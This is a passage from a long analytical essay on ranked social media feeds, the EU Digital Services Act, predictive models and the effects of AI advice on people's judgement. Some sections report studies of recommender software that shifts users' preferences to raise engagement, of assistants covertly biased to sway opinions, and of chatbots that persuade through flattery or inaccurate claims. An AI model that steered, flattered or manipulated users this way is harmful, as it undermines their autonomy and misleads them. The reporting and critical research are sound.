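In the summer of 2023, researchers paid active American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. X did not take part. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed and about 3,800 the ranked one.

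Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one led people to use X more and moved their views on several current issues to the right, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On a combined index of views on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. They did not change party or become more hostile to the other party.

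Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on any political attitude. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because three times as many people were in this part of the experiment as in the other.

A likely explanation is that ranking changed which accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed and far fewer by news organisations (11% of posts, compared with 27%). Among people new to the ranked feed, 12% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who go back to the chronological feed still follow the accounts they found while ranking was on. The researchers found that seven weeks of ranking had raised conservative accounts' share of the posts participants would see there by 9 percentage points.

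People on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, which could also explain the asymmetry, since people who care about controlling their feed may react differently when they lose that control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge they could not rule out differences in personality. They also relied mostly on participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed.

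A change of opinion does not by itself show a loss of autonomy, since some participants may have met a good argument that their old feed would never have shown them. The finding about the chronological feed is more troubling. If ranking suggested many of the accounts a user follows, changing the order of the posts can't recover her earlier choices, even though a chronological feed looks like a record of them. Alice's case is similar, because she may have discovered her taste for concerts or the platform may have created it.

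### Why the results differ

In the experiments on both Facebook and X, switching ranking off barely affected opinions within a few weeks or months. The results seem to conflict mainly because Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching ranking on. Leaving a platform altogether is a bigger change, because it removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment from 2018 in which people who left Facebook became less polarised.

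Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Party loyalty forms over many years, so seeing altered posts for seven weeks is unlikely to shift it, whereas opinions about a recent prosecution or a foreign leader are less fixed. Piccardi and colleagues changed hostility between the parties, which is usually hard to do, but they removed nearly all of the posts most likely to provoke it. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political ones, and the effects of these two changes may have partly cancelled out.

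Researchers also asked their questions at different times. Milli and colleagues had people rate their feelings straight after reading a tweet. Piccardi and colleagues found that warmth rose by 3.2 points when they asked inside the feed and by 2.1 points when they asked the next day. Guess and colleagues measured attitudes over months, by which time a brief reaction would have faded.

The platforms also differ. Political posts made up about 14% of what participants saw on Facebook in 2020 but nearly half of what they saw on X in 2023. X's effect on opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, who were more open to the conservative posts its ranking favoured. A platform whose ranking favoured both sides equally might therefore produce no average shift. Results may also change from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure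 from engagement* (2026) modelled what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. In the model, people retweeted less on average, but more in about a third of the months.

No experiment has measured the effect of a whole society using ranked feeds. Politicians and journalists learn which posts the ranking promotes and write accordingly, and their posts also appear in chronological feeds. A comparison between two groups of users cannot detect this influence because it affects both groups. The small effects in these studies are therefore compatible with a larger effect on public debate, though they are not evidence of one.

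### When the search page gives the answer

Search engines have always ranked their results and sent people to other sites to read them. Google now often puts an AI-written summary above the links. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published an analysis of 900 US adults' browsing records from March of that year. About 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

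The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. They appeared more often for long searches and for questions, and a few sentences may be enough to answer many of these. Google also objected that Pew's sample of searches was unrepresentative. But the gap is large, as one would expect if people treat the summary as the answer.

Fewer clicks do no harm when someone only wants to know the deadline for an appeal and the summary gives it correctly. But if Agnes searches for whether it is worth appealing, a short answer may hide that a tenants' charity and a government website disagree. She could find this out by opening the links, but Pew's data suggest that few people do. A right to turn off profiling would not help her, because Google could show the same summary to everyone.

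### The right to an unprofiled feed

Three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, affect feeds. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria by which they recommend content and how users can change them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly from the feed. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. Article 25 prohibits interface designs that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely.

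A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. A platform could show everyone the week's most popular posts, which might be just as angry as a personalised selection. Article 38 also lets the platform keep the feed based on profiling as the default.

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tested these rules in court shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram had an unprofiled feed, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost important functions.

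On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. The judges held that a user does not choose to turn profiling back on by moving to another part of an app. They also found that having to repeat the choice leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy, which conflicts with Article 25 as well. They ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep it on until the user changes it. Meta had argued that the order should lapse after the election, which was weeks away, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that on those terms Meta would never have had to comply.

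Meta won an extension to the end of 2025 but introduced the changes in the Netherlands six days late, on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users still had the old version in mid-March. Meta also appealed, but Bits of Freedom (2026) reported that the company withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In May Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled when Fabbri wrote in late July. The Supreme Court will decide only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but a win for Meta could still return Dutch users to the version used elsewhere in the EU.

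The order covers only the Netherlands. Meta argued that the European Commission, not national courts, should handle the matter. The Commission is the main enforcer of the DSA for very large platforms, but it had issued no official guidance on what an easily accessible control looks like. In July 2026 it announced preliminary findings that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

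China gave users a similar right earlier, in rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users choose recommendations that do not target their personal characteristics, or give them a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels used to personalise what they see, which Article 38 of the DSA does not require. But the same rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", so the state still influences what users see after they turn personalisation off.

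### Who uses the choice

Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants used X's chronological feed instead of the default ranked feed. X showed the two feeds as neighbouring tabs, so switching took very little effort. The share would probably be lower on a platform that hides the control in a menu. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, more often had a degree and used X more for serious news. An optional control therefore tends to help people who already know what they want from a feed.

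The Commission has little information on this. In August 2025 it invited bids for research into several questions, including how often people switch to an unprofiled feed or use other settings. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control that the Dutch court has given them. The order was worth making even if few do, because a person who has made a choice is entitled to have it last. But low take-up would limit how much the option can reduce the wider effects of ranking.

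Staying with a default feed is weak evidence that a person endorses it. Some people stay because they like the feed, and participants in the study by Milli and colleagues did slightly prefer ranked tweets overall. Others do not know that they have a choice, or have given up making it.

Smaller controls, such as a "not interested" button, let people correct the ranking without switching it off, but they do not always work well. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, tested YouTube's controls using data from more than 22,000 volunteers. The "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%. Twitter's 2023 formula gave this kind of feedback a high weight, and the Knight First Amendment Institute advised users to spend some time flagging what they did not want. That is sensible advice, though users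 can't easily check how the system responds. Platforms could also ask people directly whether a post was worth seeing. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven major platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back, but platforms still rely mainly on engagement.

The timing of the choice may matter as much as how easy it is. If ranking affects whom people follow early on, a user who switches it off after three years still follows accounts that the ranking led them to. Giving new users an unprofiled feed until they ask for something else might prevent this. Gauthier and colleagues did not study new accounts, so the idea remains untested, and it would have drawbacks. A newcomer who follows nobody has an empty chronological feed, and people who post all day crowd out those who post once a week. A chronological feed may also contain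 more from untrustworthy sources, as it did on Facebook in 2020. Agnes might reasonably want to drop profiling but keep some filtering.

### Feeds that other people write

Users could also choose a ranking made by someone other than the company. Bluesky, a smaller social network, has let anyone create a feed since 2023, and users can subscribe to as many as they like. One feed might show only posts about birds, and another might show posts from friends who rarely write. The company no longer decides alone what users see first, which partly answers the republican complaint about unchecked power. The author of a popular feed gains some of the same power, but subscribers can drop that feed and stay connected to their friends on the network.

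On platforms that do not offer this, outsiders can sometimes add it. The extension built by Piccardi and colleagues re-ordered posts on X without the company's help, and delayed the feed by about three seconds when a user first opened it. The researchers chose the eight features that counted against a post, but a similar tool could use a list written by the user. Agnes could ask for more on nursing courses and less on celebrity quarrels, and the model would rate posts by her request instead of guessing what she wants from her clicks. She might also ask never to hear from people she disagrees with, and the stated-preference feed in the Twitter study suggests that many users would make similar choices.

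Such tools also have practical drawbacks. The extension sent each user's feed to a remote server, so users of a commercial version would have to trust another company with a record of what they read. It could not retrieve posts that X had never sent to the browser, so to show people more hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. It worked only in Chrome and Edge, so participants had to use X through its website instead of its phone app. On a phone, an outside feed generally needs the platform's cooperation. Article 38 requires large platforms to provide their own option that is not based on profiling, but not to accept a ranking written by anyone else.

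## How well can software predict a person, and what happens when the prediction is acted on?

Feeds, benefits offices and colleges use software to infer what one person will do from records of what many other people did. A feed that misjudges someone wastes a few seconds of her time, but she may lose her rent support or a place on a course if a benefits office or a college misjudges her. The effect on her autonomy depends on how often the inference is right about her and on what the institution does with it.

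A prediction can be accurate about a group and still be of little use for any one member. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 people who each have a 10% chance of defaulting. It can expect about 100 defaults, and if the defaults are independent, the actual number will fall between about 80 and 120 95% of the time. The bank can use that estimate to price its loans, but it does not know which borrowers will default.

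Software has become fairly good at predicting groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether a simulation could predict the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys. The simulation scored 84.3%, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic data. Predicting no difference counted as half right, so the baseline was 50%.

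### Predicting how a life will go

The best-known test of individual prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017 and reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Entrants received thousands of facts about the families, collected up to the time the child was nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), 160 models competed, some using conventional statistics and others machine learning, and all predicted poorly.

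The organisers scored the models by R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average grade for every teenager scores 0. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) reports that the best score for grades was 0.19. The squared errors were therefore 81% as large as those from predicting the average, which makes the typical error only 10% smaller (the square root of 0.81 is 0.9). The winning models did only modestly better than a simple model with four variables that an expert had chosen.

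*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three possible explanations. Social scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. More data would solve the third problem but not the second.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result on a larger scale in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*. They used data on the same families but predicted 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (R² of 0.53) and the teenager's height (0.62). But a model given only a child's sex and height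 at age nine predicted height at 15 almost as well as the selected model. For the median outcome, the complex procedure improved R² by 0.01 over a model with a single variable.

These results come from a survey, and Cantrell and colleagues used half of the sample, about 2,100 families. Much larger government registers or newer methods might support better predictions. But the researchers cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large register did, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, which the register did not record.

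A college that tries to predict who will finish a nursing course faces a similar problem. It may do better than these models, since it has the applicant's marks and predicts over a shorter period, but nobody should assume that it does.

### Predicting choices and answers

Language models offer another way to predict individuals. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained further on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur receives a description of the task and a participant's choices so far, and estimates the next choice.

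Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of the training. The probability it assigned to the choices people actually made averaged about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments. This is an advance in predicting behaviour in the laboratory, but most of the choices were between things like two slot machines, and people made them a few seconds after a series of similar choices, so the results are little evidence of how well software can predict whether someone will repay a loan.

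It is also unclear how Centaur predicts people's choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. If Centaur relied on the instructions, it should have failed without them and chosen J every time when told to. Its predictions got worse, but they were still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies partly on superficial patterns in people's responses.

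*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and then filled in surveys. In a revised version of the study, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 each participant's interview and survey answers, except the answers to the questions being tested. They then asked the model to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that participant would. The participants themselves answered these questions twice, two weeks apart.

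| Source of the answer | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The personal material closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score from always giving the most common answer and the person's own consistency, which is impressive. This comparison is more informative than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which gives the simulation a score of 92% relative to the person herself. An earlier version of the study reported 85% on a measure of this kind, but always giving the most common answer would score 75% by the same method without using any information about the person.

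The simulation did much worse when participants played economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29, while assuming that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices on the two occasions differed by 0.21. People's descriptions of themselves seem to predict their opinions better than their behaviour.

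Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, obtained weaker results with "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, they asked people and their twins the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83.

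The twins' average score was 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a model given no personal information scored 0.734, and a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Hundreds of further answers about each person therefore added only 0.002 to the score, which may be due to chance. The twins were somewhat better at capturing differences between people, with an average correlation of 0.20, against 0.15 for the demographic model. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

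The two studies used different models, measures and questions, so their results are compatible. Park and colleagues asked mainly about lasting attitudes, and many of the answers could be inferred from the interviews. Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. Institutions usually want to know what someone will do, and few have information as detailed as a two-hour interview.

### What being flagged means

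When an institution looks for something rare, even a fairly good model will flag many innocent people. Suppose 500 of a benefits office's 10,000 claimants are committing fraud. A model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants will flag 400 fraudulent claimants and 950 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 | 500 |
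| Honest | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The model flags 400 of the 500 guilty people (80%) and 950 of the 9,500 innocent people (10%). About 70% of the 1,350 people flagged are therefore innocent.

This model classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 claimants correctly, so the office could truthfully call it 89.5% accurate, but a useless model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

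People easily confuse the chance that an honest claimant will be flagged, which is 10% here, with the chance that a flagged claimant is honest, which is 70%. The second figure depends on how common fraud is. If half of all claimants were fraudulent, the same model would flag 4,000 fraudulent claimants and 500 honest ones, so only 11% of those flagged would be honest. An office that buys a model tested on a group with a lot of fraud may therefore find that a much larger share of the people flagged are honest when it uses the model on ordinary claimants.

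The flag still raises the probability of fraud from 5% to about 30%, so an inspector who starts with the flagged cases will find fraud roughly six times as often as one who picks cases at random. That is a good reason to ask Agnes for her payslips, provided that whoever reads them can clear her, but not a good reason to stop her rent support before they have been checked.

### Predictions that change what they predict

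The example treats fraud as a fact that exists whatever the model predicts. Many outcomes are different, because acting on a prediction changes them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a theory of this for machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the idea with a simple formula that goes back to economists of the 1950s:

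y = R(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the prediction, y is the outcome, and R describes how the outcome responds to the prediction. The prediction comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). If ŷ and y are between 0 and 1 and R has no sudden jumps, at least one such prediction exists.

Suppose a borrower would have a 5% chance of defaulting on a cheap loan. The bank charges her more if it predicts a higher risk, and larger repayments make her more likely to default. In this invented example, her true risk is R(ŷ) = 0.05 + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the risk the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 20%, the true risk is 15%. The bank sees from its records that it was too pessimistic about such borrowers, retrains its model and predicts 15%. The lower interest rate then reduces the true risk to 12.5%. If the bank keeps retraining, its prediction and the true risk will both approach 10%.

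At that point the bank's records match its model's predictions, so an auditor who compared them would find no error. Yet half of the borrower's risk comes from the price the bank charges because of its prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, since the data no longer contradict the model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. An institution therefore cannot justify a model just by showing that its predictions came true.

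If the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out whether she would have repaid it. A prediction can also change the data that go into the next one. If Agnes takes on night shifts because the office has suspended her rent support, her income will become more uneven, which may raise her fraud score further.

Some predictions prevent what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that forecasts a clear road, which drivers then fill. Preventing the predicted outcome can be good, as when a college predicts that a student will fail and gives her a tutor to help her pass.

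### How software can gain by making users predictable

When predictions affect people, software can predict well by fitting its model to their existing behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can also change their behaviour so that it becomes easier to predict or more useful to the platform, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

Suppose a feed recommends one post per visit, and a user with broad tastes clicks on half of them. Suppose also that showing her quarrels for ten visits would lower her click rate to 30% during those visits, but leave her with a taste for quarrels and a click rate of 80%. Over 100 visits, a feed that served her original tastes would get 50 clicks. A feed that changed them would get 75, with 3 from the first ten visits and 72 from the rest. Software trained to maximise clicks over all 100 visits would tend to find the second strategy, even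 though nobody had programmed it to change her tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users who chose less randomly when they had certain preferences. Software that maximised long-term engagement pushed users towards those preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for software that considered only the next choice. But judged by users' initial preferences, their choices were worth −0.08 with the long-term software and 1.99 with the short-term software. The short-term software also shifted preferences, though less strongly.

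They then penalised the long-term software for moving users away from their original preferences, or from the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, and the value of users' choices, judged by their original preferences, rose to 6.21. A platform could in principle do the same, but it would have to accept less engagement and decide which changes of taste to penalise. Carroll and colleagues do not want software that keeps preferences fixed forever.

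The simulation is evidence that the incentive can arise, but not that any platform acts on it. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that the software would do better by shifting people's preferences, and they say that nobody has measured how much manipulative shifting happens in practice. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on X led people to follow new accounts, but it may not have made them more predictable. X's published formula scores likely reactions to individual posts, which is closer to the short-term software in the simulation.

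### The objection to being treated as a statistic

Even if the benefits office had a far better model, and only 5% of the people it flagged were honest, Agnes could still complain that the office had judged her by what other people did. A guilty claimant could make the same complaint, because the office would have treated him as a fraudster for resembling other fraudsters, without looking at his own conduct. In Feinberg's terms, both would be claiming a right to be treated as people who run their own lives, and a more accurate model would not satisfy that claim.

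Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue for a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Any rule that works well on average will fail for some people. The right requires the decision-maker to consider whether a person might be one of them, and to take more care when a mistake would do more harm. The decision-maker should also consider how far the rule reflects the person's circumstances and how much uncertainty remains. The right does not exempt anyone from the rule or guarantee a favourable result. An advertiser could meet this requirement with almost no effort, but an office about to stop someone's rent support would have to do more.

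*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticises predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and make decisions about them on that basis. Courts do this when they use a risk score to decide whom to detain before trial. The paper argues that the same flaws recur across very different systems and that redesign does not easily remove them, although developers defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient.

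Social outcomes are hard to predict, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. The data also often record a substitute for what the institution cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Even a good prediction may not identify a good decision. A court that knows a defendant is likely to miss a hearing still does not know whether a text message reminding him would be enough. "Against Predictive Optimization" therefore argues that developers should have to justify using a system that bases decisions on such predictions, and that its subjects should not have to prove it is harmful.

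The college that rejected Agnes may have used a system of this kind. The fraud score is slightly different because it concerns something that has already happened and the office can check. Agnes can refute it with her payslips, but she has no similar way to prove that she would have finished a course she wasn't allowed to start.

Her consent would not fully answer these objections either, because the model learned from other people's data. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, argues that the data people unintentionally produce through everyday use of digital media help others control and discriminate against people around the world. He therefore treats responsibility for these systems as collective and political, not just individual.

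The main reply is that human judgement also generalises. A caseworker who believes Agnes after meeting her is relying on his experience of how honest people behave, which amounts to an unwritten statistic. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended generalisation along these lines. Software at least applies the same rule to everyone, and researchers can count its errors more easily than a caseworker's.

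This reply refutes the idea that only machines treat people as members of groups. It is less effective against the right to be an exception, which allows generalisation as long as other evidence can override it. If Agnes explains that she works for two agencies with different paydays, a caseworker can drop his suspicion immediately, while a model with no data on paydays can't take her explanation into account. But the caseworker may refuse to listen, and an engineer could add paydays to the model.

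Adding personal information makes predictions more specific to the individual. Park and colleagues found that a simulation based on demographic facts agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation 75% of the time. With the interview and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. Collecting that information took hours of questions about people's families, money and beliefs. Agnes might reasonably prefer that an office know less about her and use a cruder rule, as long as she can explain herself when it goes wrong.

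### Does being predictable make a choice less free?

Agnes's sister can predict that Agnes will hand in a wallet she finds on the bus. The prediction is reliable because Agnes is honest, and it does not make her any less free. On accounts of autonomy based on endorsement or responsiveness to reasons, a person who consistently acts on her own values should be fairly predictable to anyone who knows those values. Agnes could make herself harder to predict by tossing a coin to decide what to do, but this would not give her more control over her life.

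Some philosophers think that no choice is free if earlier causes determine it. Software that correctly predicts 73% of survey answers does little to establish that earlier causes determine people's choices. If determinism did rule out freedom, it would do so whether or not anybody made predictions.

Predictability is more worrying when someone can predict a choice without considering the person's reasons. If the vitamin shop can predict that Agnes will accept any pre-ticked box, whatever the product or price, she is not responding to reasons when she buys. Liu and Ding may have found a mild version of this. When they gave Centaur only the sequence of people's choices, with no information about the task, it still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. People may have tended to repeat or alternate their answers. That would not be surprising in a long, tedious experiment, and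 it does not show that they choose jobs or friends the same way.

Even a correct prediction can take away a person's options when someone acts on it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. If the college had written down that Agnes would drop out and locked the note in a drawer, her options would have stayed the same. It took one away by refusing her a place because of the prediction. The shop leaves her options open but uses its prediction to get around her judgement. A republican would add that the note in the drawer already matters if the college can use it whenever it likes.

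Telling a person about a prediction can increase her control. If Agnes learns that applicants with her marks often struggle with the mathematics in the course, she can study it beforehand and prove the prediction wrong. A feed that shifts her preferences gives her no such opportunity, because nobody tells her it is happening, and the shift makes her easier to predict.

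## Does relying on AI advice weaken people's own judgement?

When Agnes asks an AI assistant whether to challenge the suspension of her rent support, she still makes the decision herself. But relying on such advice could weaken her judgement. Her opinions might shift without her noticing, she might lose skills she no longer practises, or she might stop checking whether the advice is any good.

People can follow advice without losing autonomy, because competence includes knowing when someone else knows better. A person with chest pains, for example, would be unwise to diagnose them herself just to prove her independence. Evidence that people follow an AI assistant's advice therefore does little to show that it weakens their judgement. Stronger evidence would be that they follow it when it is wrong, do worse once it is gone, or hold opinions without realising that they came from it.

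### Opinions that shift while people write

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for one side, but did not tell the participants.

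People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said their own view was that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Each assistant shifted people's stated views by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

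Laziness explains only part of the shift towards the assistant's view. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's side. Only about 10% of participants noticed the assistant's bias when it agreed with them, and about 30% when it did not. But the researchers did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, because they feared that people would stick to whatever they had said. They also surveyed participants in the same session, and the shift may have faded by the next day.

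Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, confirmed the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. The researchers attribute the shift to people in effect writing the biased view themselves, which psychologists already knew could change attitudes.

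The warnings failed, which casts doubt on disclosure as a solution. A company that warned its users could deny that its influence was hidden, but their opinions would still shift as before.

### Chatbots that argue and flatter

Chatbots can also argue with people directly. In experiments published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models became more persuasive when developers trained or instructed them to persuade, largely because they included more factual claims in their replies. The same methods tended to make the claims less accurate. Someone who changes her mind because of such claims is responding to reasons, but this does little for her autonomy if many of the claims are false and she cannot tell which.

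*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn which chatbots to trust. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants could see how reliable the chatbot was over the first four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much they still relied on it.

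When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, but Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. They deliberately chose hard questions. Students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants often had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against.

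Many personal decisions provide no feedback either. If Agnes takes an AI assistant's advice not to appeal, she will never learn whether she would have won, and she may trust the assistant just as much when she next uses it.

Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advisers, who were other participants. People followed the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65% of the time. In the transcripts, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but it may not have caused that success, because people who were already about to agree may have attracted more compliments. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting.

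### When people stop checking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately gives a particular task to a tool such as a calculator.

Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

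In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were more confident than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

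Shaw and Nave reduced the problem but did not remove it. In their third experiment, they paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Feedback was also the deciding factor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which suggests that people can check advice if they find out soon enough that it was bad.

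"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. Shaw and Nave use the term whenever someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, but they cannot tell whether that person checked the explanation and found it convincing. Ordinary chatbots solve such puzzles easily, so participants had good reason to trust this one.

Trusting it even paid off on average. If the chatbot is right half the time, the figures from the first experiment give people with access an average score of 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, access breaks even when

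0.71p + 0.315(1 − p) = 0.458

which gives a p of about 0.36. Assuming that people use it in the same way, a chatbot that is right more often than that raises their score. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw himself says that AI can improve judgement in many settings and that the difficulty is knowing when it is helping. Skipping the check is a reasonable policy for puzzles, where every mistake costs the same. It is a poor one for Agnes, who could lose her home over a single mistake.

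People who stop checking may also find it hard to start again. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the code and information that AI gave them. When they got stuck, some asked AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. One said the AI changed so many things at once that it was hard to tell whether it was on the right track. The students' accounts make this pattern plausible but do not show how common it is.

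### What happens to skill

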